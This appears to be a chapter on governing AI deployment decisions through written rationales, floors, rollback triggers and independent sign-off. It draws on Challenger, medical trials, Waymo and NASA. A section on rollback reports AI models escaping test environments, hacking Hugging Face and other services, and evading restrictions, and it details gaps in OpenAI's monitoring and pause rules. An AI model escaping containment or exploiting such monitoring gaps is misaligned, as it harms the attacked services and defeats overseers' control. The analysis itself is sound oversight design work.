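Hardy asked Thiokol to put the new recommendation in writing, and a vice-president, Joseph Kilminster, signed and faxed it at 11:45 pm. NASA therefore had a written rationale, signed by a named person before the launch, but it did harm. The fax gave the managers' conclusion and left out the engineers' dissent. Marshall's director, William Lucas, saw it at about five the next morning and took the matter as settled. He told the commission that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

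That night, Mulloy did telephone Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, but about a different problem. The seas were too rough for the ships that recovered used boosters, so NASA risked losing some parachutes. NASA's launch criteria included an advisory limit for sea conditions, which required the two men to discuss the problem, and Aldrich decided to go ahead. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, because no launch criterion covered their temperature and he thought the matter was resolved, so Aldrich did not hear about the danger to the crew. The Presidential Commission noted that nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the conference call. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

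### Do written reasons change decisions?

Kilminster wrote his reasons after the decision, for a customer that had made its wishes clear. Written reasons can work much better when people must give them while still deciding. Some of the best evidence comes from doctors who prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that the drugs cannot treat. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for a large American trial, was based on the suspicion that many of these doctors already know the guidelines, so more education would achieve little.

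The researchers randomly assigned whole medical practices to receive none, some or all of three interventions. In one of these, a doctor who prescribed an antibiotic for an unsuitable diagnosis was asked to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record for colleagues to see. If the doctor typed nothing, the record noted that there was no justification. The doctor could avoid either entry by cancelling the prescription.

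*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker et al., 2016) reports the results of the trial, which covered 248 clinicians in 47 practices for 18 months. With the justification requirement, inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. It also fell in practices with no intervention, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the requirement accounts for about 7 percentage points of the 18-point drop.

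Much of the benefit disappeared when the requirement ended. Linder and colleagues (2017) followed the practices for another year. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the practices that had required justifications and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control practices, so the gap shrank from about 8 points to less than 2. Doctors had apparently been responding to the prompt and had not formed a lasting habit. A company that drops written rationales once its judges seem to no longer need them should expect a similar decline.

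Other trials in medicine had broadly similar results. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials, found that interventions with accountability and feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than communication training or stand-alone digital tools did.

A weak override at a deployment gate is easier to justify in writing than a bad prescription for a cold, though. The doctors knew what the guidelines recommended, and a prescription that goes against them is hard to defend. Judges at a gate often face evidence that supports a reasonable argument either way.

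Sales forecasters are closer to this situation, since some of their adjustments are well founded and others are just tinkering. Goodwin tested a requirement for reasons in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000). People who had to ask to change a forecast and give a reason made fewer needless changes, but still made the changes needed for special events. This is the effect a gate should have, since a judge with a real reason loses only a few minutes by writing it down.

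### Better judgement or better excuses

Psychologists have found that accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself, can also make judgement worse. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed when it reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or increases it. They concluded that people think more carefully and critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, be interested in how people reached the decision, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

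People behave differently when these conditions change. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to move towards it, which saves them the work of thinking. If they have already committed themselves, they look for arguments to defend themselves. Tetlock told the journalist Beck that accountability almost always influences decisions, but that "it's not always good".

Thiokol's managers met almost none of the helpful conditions. They knew that Marshall wanted a different answer, they were writing for their customer, and they wrote down their final reasons only after deciding. Marshall's staff were well informed, but this did not help once they had announced their own view.

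Experienced professionals can respond in the same way. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to.

At the retailer, the judges should therefore know before they see the audit that any override will need a written rationale. The chief executive, who will read it, should not tell them beforehand how much the launch matters, and should ask how they weighed the evidence, not only whether the expansion went well. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that emphasise the benefits of judging people on how they decide, but warns of blind spots in that research. At a gate, people may learn to write impeccable documents for poor decisions. The retailer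 can guard against this by checking whether the predictions in old rationales came true.

### A floor without exceptions

A company could avoid excuses by allowing no exceptions. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom et al., 2010) describes a test of a nearly absolute rule. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding when taken with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a system that almost completely blocked orders for the combination or to a control group without the block.

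With the block, clinicians dropped the second drug after 57% of alerts (111 of 194), compared with 13.5% (20 of 148) in the control group. But the block also delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

Four delays are too few to show that the block did more harm than good, since it may also have prevented some bleeding. They do show that a rule written for typical cases will sometimes stop someone who needs an exception. Most warning systems avoid this by leaving the choice to the doctor. *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Davis, 2005), for example, describes one in which a doctor who saw an alert could proceed with the order, revise it, stop it, or request a laboratory test.

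How few exceptions a company should allow to a floor depends largely on how much harm a delay would do. The retailer can usually wait two weeks for another audit, so it needs far fewer exceptions than a hospital, where some patients cannot safely wait a day for a drug. A floor against a catastrophic harm might reasonably have no exceptions, except where the hold itself could cause a similar catastrophe.

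### Making exceptions costly to claim

The economics paper *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) analyses how to allow exceptions without inviting too many requests. It extends models in which a principal limits the choices of a better-informed agent who always wants a little too much. Here, the principal can also pay to check what the agent knows. If checking is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent may choose anything up to the threshold, but must request a check to go beyond it, and then gets whatever the facts justify.

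The retailer could use the same arrangement for the size of an expansion. The judges could approve up to 12,000 tasks a day on the existing evidence, which the retailer gathered at a sixth of that volume. If the team wanted 20,000, it would have to request a new audit at a higher volume and accept the number of tasks that the audit supports.

When checking costs more, Halac and Yared find that the principal may do better to check only requests of intermediate size and leave the largest unchecked. A likely reason is that someone who wants slightly too much would not dishonestly request the largest option, because it is far more than they want. This would be a poor rule for a gate, where the largest expansions can do the most damage and some teams always want the maximum. However, the simpler escape clause is always best if the principal cannot commit to a decision that the result of a check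 shows to be bad. That is probably the realistic case, since a chief executive who has just read that the agent is safe will rarely keep it on hold only to discourage future requests.

The model shows when checking is worthwhile, but a company must also decide who pays for it. Suppose an extra audit costs \$30,000 and reliably shows whether the expansion is safe, and that wrongly holding a safe expansion costs the retailer \$200,000. The audit is worthwhile if the chance that the expansion is safe is above 15%, because

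$$0.15 \times 200{,}000 = 30{,}000.$$

If the chief executive's office pays for waiver requests, a team loses nothing by asking after every failed test, however poor its chances. If the team pays from its own budget whether or not it gets the waiver, and would itself gain \$200,000 from a safe launch, it will ask only when it thinks its chance is above 15%. Its interests then match the company's. A team whose members would earn large bonuses from the launch would need to pay more.

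A rich team will hardly notice having to pay for a waiver, but the retailer could also require the chief executive to report each waiver to the board by name, or give the waived expansion a lower volume than the team requested. Granting waivers was very easy for Mulloy by comparison. He had to present data at a review that was taking place anyway, and nobody above Marshall knew that he was granting an exception.

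### A model rationale

The retailer's agent made five unauthorised changes in its two-week audit, so it met the floor, which allows up to seven. But complaints during the audit were twice their usual level, and the judges want to override that indicator. The head of operations might write:

> I am approving an expansion from 2,000 to 12,000 tasks a day from 21 October, although complaints rose from their usual 3 per 1,000 tasks to 6. Our policy is to hold above 4.
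>
> I believe the postal strike of 1–12 October caused the increase. Two people from outside the agent's team read all 168 complaints. Ninety were about late or missing parcels, and the other 78 come to 2.8 per 1,000 tasks. Complaints also doubled among customers whom our clerks served.
>
> The agent could have caused some of these complaints by entering wrong addresses. The reviewers compared the address on each of the 90 parcels with the customer's request and found no error. Priya Shah, who runs customer service, still disagrees with this decision. She thinks we should wait until the missing parcels arrive.
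>
> I will have been wrong if complaints are above 4 per 1,000 tasks in the week of 2–8 November, when the post should be back to normal, or if we find that the agent sent even one of the 90 parcels to the wrong address. In either case this approval ends that day.
>
> Otherwise it expires on 16 November. Unless the gate has made a new decision by then, the agent returns to 2,000 tasks a day. Nobody may cite this approval as a reason for another one.
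>
> Daniel Reyes, head of operations, 20 October, 3 pm

The reason is specific enough for someone else to check. "The complaints are not representative" would have sounded just as plausible without committing Reyes to any checkable claim. The comparison with the clerks is particularly useful because the strike also affected the clerks' customers, whom the agent did not serve.

Reyes also stated in advance what evidence would prove him wrong. At 12,000 tasks a day, the retailer will handle 84,000 tasks in the test week. If the complaint rate is back to normal, it should receive about 252 complaints. It would need more than 336 to pass the limit, so bad luck alone is very unlikely to prove him wrong. NASA made a similar prediction in its 1984 reasoning about the O-rings, that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. If its acceptance of the damage had ended automatically when a ring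 lost more than that, NASA would have had to make a new case in the summer of 1985 for flying.

The override ends on its expiry date unless somebody renews it, so it cannot continue just because nobody reviewed it. Shah's dissent gives the chief executive someone to call, which Lucas did not have when he read Kilminster's fax. The signature makes one person answerable, but it should not be used to blame Reyes for an honest mistake, or future judges will hold every deployment.

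If the audit had found eight unauthorised changes, Reyes could not have approved the expansion, however good his rationale. He would have had to ask the chief executive for a waiver, and the postal strike would not have justified one. A good reason for a waiver is that holding would be more dangerous than going ahead. For example, thieves might have learned to fool the clerks, who are now making 40 unauthorised changes per 10,000 tasks. The chief executive could then let the agent take over some of the clerks' work for two weeks while staff fix the problem. An argument that the floor is too strict is a reason to propose changing it for everyone, not to exempt one team.

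## Rollback triggers set in advance

Daniel Reyes's approval ends early if complaints stay above the limit in the first week of November. He wrote that condition for one decision, but the retailer could attach a rollback trigger to every expansion. The trigger would also protect customers if a safe agent later became unsafe, for example because thieves had learned a new trick.

### The five parts of a trigger

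Suppose the agent has reached 20,000 tasks a day. After every account change, the retailer texts the account holder, who can reply that they did not request it. The retailer's trigger is:

If account holders report five or more unauthorised changes in a block of 10,000 tasks, the agent returns to 2,000 tasks a day within 15 minutes and stays there until a new expansion passes the gate.

The rule fixes a signal (the reports), a threshold (five in a block), an action (the return to 2,000 tasks a day), a time limit (15 minutes) and who may restart (the people at the gate). If one is missing, people can argue about it while thieves are getting into accounts. Without the time limit, staff could investigate for three days while the agent keeps running. If the rule didn't specify who may restart, the agent's team could switch it back to full volume the same evening.

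Unlike a floor, a trigger applies after the expansion has begun, and much weaker evidence is enough to set it off. This agent normally makes one unauthorised change per block, so five reports in one block mean that something has probably changed, even though they do not show that the agent's true rate is above the floor's limit of 5 per 10,000.

With a trigger set in advance, a pause happens unless somebody breaks a rule to prevent it, which is also why clinical trials have stopping rules. A company without a trigger can still pause a system after something goes wrong, perhaps just as quickly and wisely, but somebody has to propose the pause before anyone knows the cause and persuade colleagues who would rather keep the service running.

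### How sensitive a trigger should be

At 20,000 tasks a day, the agent completes two blocks a day, or 730 a year. If it makes $\lambda$ unauthorised changes per block on average, and one doesn't make another more likely, the chance of at least $k$ in a block is

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - e^{-\lambda}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\lambda^i}{i!}.$$

With the normal rate of 1 and a threshold of 5, the chance of a false rollback is about 0.37% per block, or 2.7 false rollbacks in 730 blocks. If a fault raises the rate to 6, the chance of a rollback is 71% per block. The table compares three thresholds. Its last column gives the average number of unauthorised changes between the start of the fault and the rollback, assuming the fault starts at the beginning of a block and staff count the reports at the end of each block.

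| Threshold | False rollbacks a year | Chance of catching a rise to 6 in the first block | Unauthorised changes before the rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 85% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 71% | 8.4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 55% | 10.8 |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 prevents only slightly more than one unauthorised change per fault and causes eleven more false rollbacks a year. It also makes each alarm less credible. If the agent develops one such fault a year, a real fault triggers about a quarter of rollbacks at a threshold of 5, but only one in fifteen at a threshold of 4.

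The retailer gains more by acting faster. If it rolls the agent back when the fifth report arrives rather than at the end of the block, the average harm falls from 8.4 unauthorised changes to 6.3. The number of false rollbacks stays the same, because the same blocks reach five reports either way. A slow signal is much more harmful than a slightly wrong threshold. If the retailer relied on complaints that took a week to arrive, the faulty agent would make another 84 unauthorised changes in the meantime.

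The trigger is poor at catching smaller faults. If the rate rises only to 3 per block, each block has an 18% chance of reaching five, so the agent runs for nearly three days on average and makes about 16 unauthorised changes before the rollback starts. A second trigger could count unauthorised changes over a whole week, in which a normal agent makes 14. A threshold of 27 would give a false alarm about once in fifteen years and have a 99% chance of catching a rise to 3 per block in the first full week. Since that rate is still within the retailer's limit, the second trigger could prompt a milder response, such as an investigation and a ban on further expansion.

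These figures depend on knowing the normal rate. Suppose it doubles to 2 per block every December, when shoppers are busier and thieves more active. The retailer should then expect more than three false rollbacks that month, more than in the rest of the year combined. People would be tempted to switch the trigger off for the holidays, when customers may need it most. The retailer would do better to set a separate December threshold in the summer.

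### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused its own work several times in 2026, mostly without having committed to do so beforehand. OpenAI said in July that it had paused its long-running model in response to what staff had observed, and it cited no threshold that the model had crossed.

The new safeguards for that model did include a trigger, a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish and can pause a session if the model seems to be getting around a restriction. The user then reviews what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, but the user deciding whether to resume also wants the work finished.

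The pauses that followed were larger. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes what the company stopped afterwards. Separately, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

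| What OpenAI paused | Had it committed to this in advance? |
|---|---|
| Models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access, immediately after the Hugging Face incident | It cited no earlier rule |
| Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | It cited no earlier rule |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | It cited no earlier rule |
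| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, from 7 August | Yes, in its 2025 framework |

Under the framework, OpenAI had promised a halt at the Critical threshold, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the slowdown as required by the framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, also describes a prior commitment to pause. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, and confirmed the crossing only in September.

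OpenAI's halt was only partial, though. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued because it met the new security requirements, while many other Astra and cyber-related projects were still on hold in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This may well be consistent with the framework, which promises a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. But it means the company obliged to stop also wrote the conditions for continuing, after the threshold had been reached.

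The pauses OpenAI had not committed to in advance may have been the right decisions, and OpenAI gave up a lot to make them. But they are weaker evidence of what it will do next time, because a company that pauses at its own discretion can also choose not to.

### The 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI also introduced a trigger that is close to complete. Automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring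 adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so staff who are unsure after half an hour should stop. The published rule does not specify who may restart the activity. It also lets the research team, which presumably wants its run to finish, help judge whether the alarm is false.

In addition to that half hour, OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes for the alert itself, so a model could act for an hour between the first suspicion and the pause. The retailer's agent would complete about 830 tasks in that time.

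A rollback can fail even when the signal, the threshold and the people on call all work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model got out of a restricted training environment, and the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. A person acknowledged the alert three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Someone who acknowledges an alert may reasonably assume that the automatic shutdown has worked, so a trigger should also require a named person to confirm that the system has stopped.

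OpenAI then paused training a second time. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

By November, OpenAI had built a central system for stopping models in its research clusters. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to stop and the end of the model's output. If the stopping system goes down, the models stop too, which is a sensible response to September's failure. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other signals, a person must still decide to stop, and the 35 seconds start only after that decision.

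### Waymo's freeway rides

Waymo halted freeway rides in California twice in 2026. The first halt came after its cars drove into construction zones on 18 May, and it led to a restriction and corrective steps. Driverless cars later returned to the freeways, and the problem came back.

In the second case, the regulator acted first. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit on 11 November. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. On another freeway, a Waymo car had tried to pass a police vehicle that was slowing traffic, according to Campbell's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The order became public only on 17 November, and Waymo voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets, according to Technopolis News' *California orders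 Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Despite that headline, the DMV's order applied only in California. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) lists five areas with freeway service, so the voluntary pause covered Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

The DMV judged after the event that the repeated incursions were an "imminent hazard to public safety". There was no fixed number of incursions at which the service had to stop. A broad standard like this covers surprises, such as a car that tries to overtake the police during a traffic break, which few people writing a trigger would have thought of. But it also lets the company carry on until an official is convinced there is a hazard.

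Waymo could also have set a trigger. When it resumed freeway rides after May, it could have promised to suspend them everywhere the next time a driverless car entered an active freeway work zone. The first of the three cars on Route 101 would then have triggered the suspension, although this would have kept the other two out only if Waymo had noticed in time. A single mistake in many thousands of trips is weak evidence about the whole fleet, but it is stronger evidence that a particular fix has failed, which was what Waymo most needed to know.

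The DMV limited the rollback well. Waymo's cars continued to serve ordinary streets. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company could also keep testing on freeways with trained specialists. Waymo could therefore gather evidence about a fix without carrying passengers in driverless cars on the roads where they had failed.

### Harm that continues after the stop

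The calculation for the retailer is based on the assumption that harm ends when the agent stops. Engineers who pump water deep underground have learned that serious harm can continue after they stop. Pumping can set off earthquakes, so many projects follow a "traffic light" rule. While tremors stay small, the light is green and pumping continues. At amber, engineers proceed with caution or pump more slowly, and at red they stop.

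In December 2006, engineers in Basel, Switzerland, were forcing water into hot rock about five kilometres down for a geothermal plant. After a tremor of magnitude 2.6, they followed their rule and stopped pumping. A tremor of magnitude 3.4 shook the city later the same day. Since energy grows about 32-fold with each step of magnitude, it released about

$$10^{1.5 \times (3.4 - 2.6)} \approx 16$$

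times as much energy as the one that had led them to stop. Three more tremors above magnitude 3 followed over the next two months. The engineers had turned off the pumps, but the pressure already in the rock went on spreading and reached new faults.

Setting the trigger earlier helps when the growth after a stop is roughly predictable. If tremors can grow by 0.8 in magnitude after pumping stops and the largest acceptable tremor is 3.0, pumping should stop at 2.2. Britain set a much lower limit, making fracking companies pause at magnitude 0.5, which people rarely feel. A site in Lancashire still had a tremor of 2.9 in August 2019, about three days after pumping had stopped. In Pohang, South Korea, an earthquake of about magnitude 5.5 injured dozens of people in November 2017, two months after the last pumping at a geothermal site. A government commission concluded that the pumping had triggered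 the earthquake. The growth after the stop was far larger than the earlier tremors had suggested.

Many harms from AI systems have a similar delay. If the retailer's agent has given thieves the payment details of 200 customers, a rollback won't stop the thieves from using them next month. The trigger should therefore also include steps to contain harm already under way, such as freezing the affected accounts. If nobody can say how far a harm might grow after a rollback, the gate has to rely on its floors and judges instead of the trigger.

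### Expansions that cannot be reversed

Some expansions cannot be rolled back. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can delete its own copy and publish a warning, but it cannot recall copies that other people have made. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days only because people used the model through OpenAI's own service.

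A working rollback trigger lets the judges approve an expansion when they are less sure it is safe. If wrongly approving an expansion is a hundred times as bad as wrongly holding it, they should hold whenever the chance that it is unsafe is above about 1%. A trigger that reliably prevents nine tenths of the harm makes a wrong approval only ten times as bad, which raises the limit to about 9%. The limit stays at 1% for published weights, because they can't be recalled. If the trigger works only half the time, a wrong approval is on average 55 times as bad and the limit is 1.8%, so an untested trigger justifies hardly any extra risk. The retailer should rehearse its rollback before the expansion by setting off a false signal and timing how long the agent takes to stop.

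Developers who want to publish a model's weights can first offer the model through their own service, where rollback triggers still work, and publish the weights after some months without serious trouble. Those months provide useful but incomplete evidence, because people who hold the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, while users of the hosted version cannot. The judges therefore also need tests of what the model can do without its safeguards. Supporters of open release reply that comparable models are often already available, so one more adds little risk. The judges should consider this where it is true, although the argument has the same weakness as any relative floor.

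Ordinary expansions can also become irreversible by accident. The retailer's trigger sends 18,000 tasks a day back to its clerks. If the retailer has dismissed most of the clerks to save money, customers with locked accounts will wait for weeks, and managers will be very reluctant to let the rollback happen. The rollback also improves safety only if the clerks are safer than the faulty agent. If they make 8 unauthorised changes per 10,000 tasks and the agent makes 6, the rollback leads to about four more unauthorised changes a day. Returning to an earlier version of the agent would be better, but the retailer can do that only if it has kept one ready.

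### Restarting

A restart restores the system's users or permissions, so it is an expansion and needs its own gate. The original approval no longer justifies it, because the approvers did not know about the fault.

Waymo's freeway rides show the danger of restarting without evidence that the cause is gone, since the corrective steps after May did not prevent the same kind of incident in November. The operators at Pohang had a similar warning in April 2017, when an earthquake just above magnitude 3 followed a round of pumping. They began pumping again in August, three months before the damaging earthquake. In both cases, restarting should have required evidence that the cause was gone, and a quiet period without driving or pumping could not provide it.

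OpenAI gathered better evidence before it restored access to its long-running model in 2026. Staff recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran it with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Replaying known failures is a good minimum, but a model can pass that test and still fail in a new way.

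The conditions for restarting varied. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its large training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller runs. TechSpot reports that after the September escape, OpenAI planned to resume only after checking its fixes and completing further adversarial tests. It stopped training the model involved for good and planned a new run. The DMV set the most open-ended condition. Waymo must show that it has taken effective corrective action, and the DMV decides when it has done so.

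A strict restart rule increases the harm from each false alarm. Suppose the retailer's agent must pass the two-week audit again at 2,000 tasks a day before it can return to full volume. False alarms would then keep a good agent at the lower volume about 9% of the time with a threshold of 5, and about 35% of the time with a threshold of 4. A company that ignored the restart rule when choosing its threshold could lose much of its planned expansion.

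The retailer can shorten the wait without lowering the standard. Someone outside the agent's team should first read the five reports that caused the rollback. If one customer had forgotten asking for a change, the true count was four and the agent can resume the same day. If all five were real, the retailer still needs 28,000 audited tasks, but it could collect them in three days instead of fourteen by running 10,000 a day. An agent that still has the fault would make about 17 unauthorised changes over those tasks at either speed, so the faster test does no more harm, as long as staff have looked for a cause first.

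## Independent sign-off

The retailer also needs its fraud team's consent before any expansion. The fraud team reports to the finance director, and the agent's team reports to the head of operations. These separate reporting lines don't guarantee independence. If the finance director has promised the board savings that depend on moving work from clerks to the agent, the fraud team answers to someone who wants the expansion.

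### The parts of independence

Few people can say whether a reviewer is "independent", but anyone who can see the contracts and organisation chart can answer five narrower questions.

| Question | The retailer's answer | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The finance director | The head of operations can ask for someone more helpful |
| Who pays? | The finance department's budget | Bonuses depend on the agent's savings |
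| Whom does the reviewer answer to? | The finance director | The finance director has promised those savings |
| What may the reviewer see? | All logs, chosen by the fraud team | The agent's team prepares a summary instead |
| What can the reviewer do? | Block the expansion | The gate treats a refusal as advice |

An outside professor who works for free has no fee to lose by objecting, but may miss problems if they see only a summary. An employee who can read every log and block deployment may still worry that objecting would hurt their chances of promotion.

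### Auditors paid from a common pool

The strongest evidence that such details matter comes from Gujarat, an Indian state where heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. In a two-year experiment at 473 plants, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned about half to a new auditing system, while the others went on choosing and paying their own auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

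The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Their false readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them.

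Plant emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The auditors could not close a plant, but the regulator that read their reports could.

The researchers changed how auditors were appointed, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. A company that copied only the random assignment might see much less improvement. A chimney measurement is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether an AI model has harmful aims. The retailer's count of unauthorised changes is similarly easy to repeat, because a second auditor can recheck the same tasks.

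### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had made a hole in the wing. NASA's requirements did not allow the tank to shed dangerous debris, but foam had come off on so many flights that managers regarded it as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff depended for money on the programmes they were meant to oversee. The board's 2003 report also found that 3,233 of the 4,222 items in the most critical category, where a failure could destroy the shuttle, had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

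The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board wanted to take the power to grant waivers away from managers with a launch date to meet, like the one who, before Challenger, could waive a launch constraint he had imposed himself.

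NASA created the authority and first put its chief engineer in charge, with a named expert for each technical field. It soon loosened this design, moving much of the engineering authority to the directors of its field centres in 2006. The directors are outside a programme's chain of command, and NASA funds their technical authority separately, but their centres depend on the programmes for work. Managers must get the authority's agreement before they accept certain safety risks, and disputes can go up to NASA's administrator.

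In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off one part of its external tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. Neither official appealed, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right.

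At NASA, a no stops a launch unless the head of the agency overrules it. When Griffin overruled objections in 2006, he knew exactly who objected and why. The director at Marshall did not have that information on the morning of Challenger's launch.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some Boeing employees act on its behalf. These "authorised representatives" check designs and tests against the FAA's rules. The FAA once appointed such representatives individually, but under a system Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose and managed them.

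The FAA delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. Each transfer may have been sensible, but together they left the FAA itself checking only about one plan in eight.

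The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some authorised representatives knew of the test but did not tell the FAA. The report also cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

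These employees formally had more power than most reviewers, because a representative who refused to approve a design could stop the FAA's certificate until someone resolved the problem. But that power is of little use if the reviewer's manager wants the approval. In 2020, Congress changed the appointment rule to require the FAA to approve each person a large manufacturer selects, and it prohibited companies from interfering with their work.

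The FAA had reasons to delegate. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and \$1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also know its aircraft better than almost anyone outside the company. A government that wanted to check every AI release would face similar shortages of staff, money and expertise, with much less time per product.

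### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. It recommends what safeguards a highly capable model needs before release, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The group makes the final decision only on more technical matters, such as approving the threat models that describe how a capability could lead to severe harm.

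The group therefore cannot block a deployment, but the board can. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Staff without a veto can also get a release held back, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns. But they have to persuade leaders who want the release.

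### Anthropic's Trust and its outside reviewers

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment can go ahead. The officer's duties include approving deployments, so the officer's refusal should stop a deployment, but the policy has no procedure for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive.

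After they decide, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The Trust's consent is required only if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors' models would create much of the danger anyway. In that case, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. This is a useful check on relative standards, but it depends on Anthropic's own staff first acknowledging how much they are relying on the comparison.

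Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has also had to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, and it can request an outside review itself. Anthropic excludes reviewing organisations with a financial interest in the company, and individual reviewers who have relatives, partners or housemates there. It also wants to avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and can publish criticism, but they cannot block a deployment.

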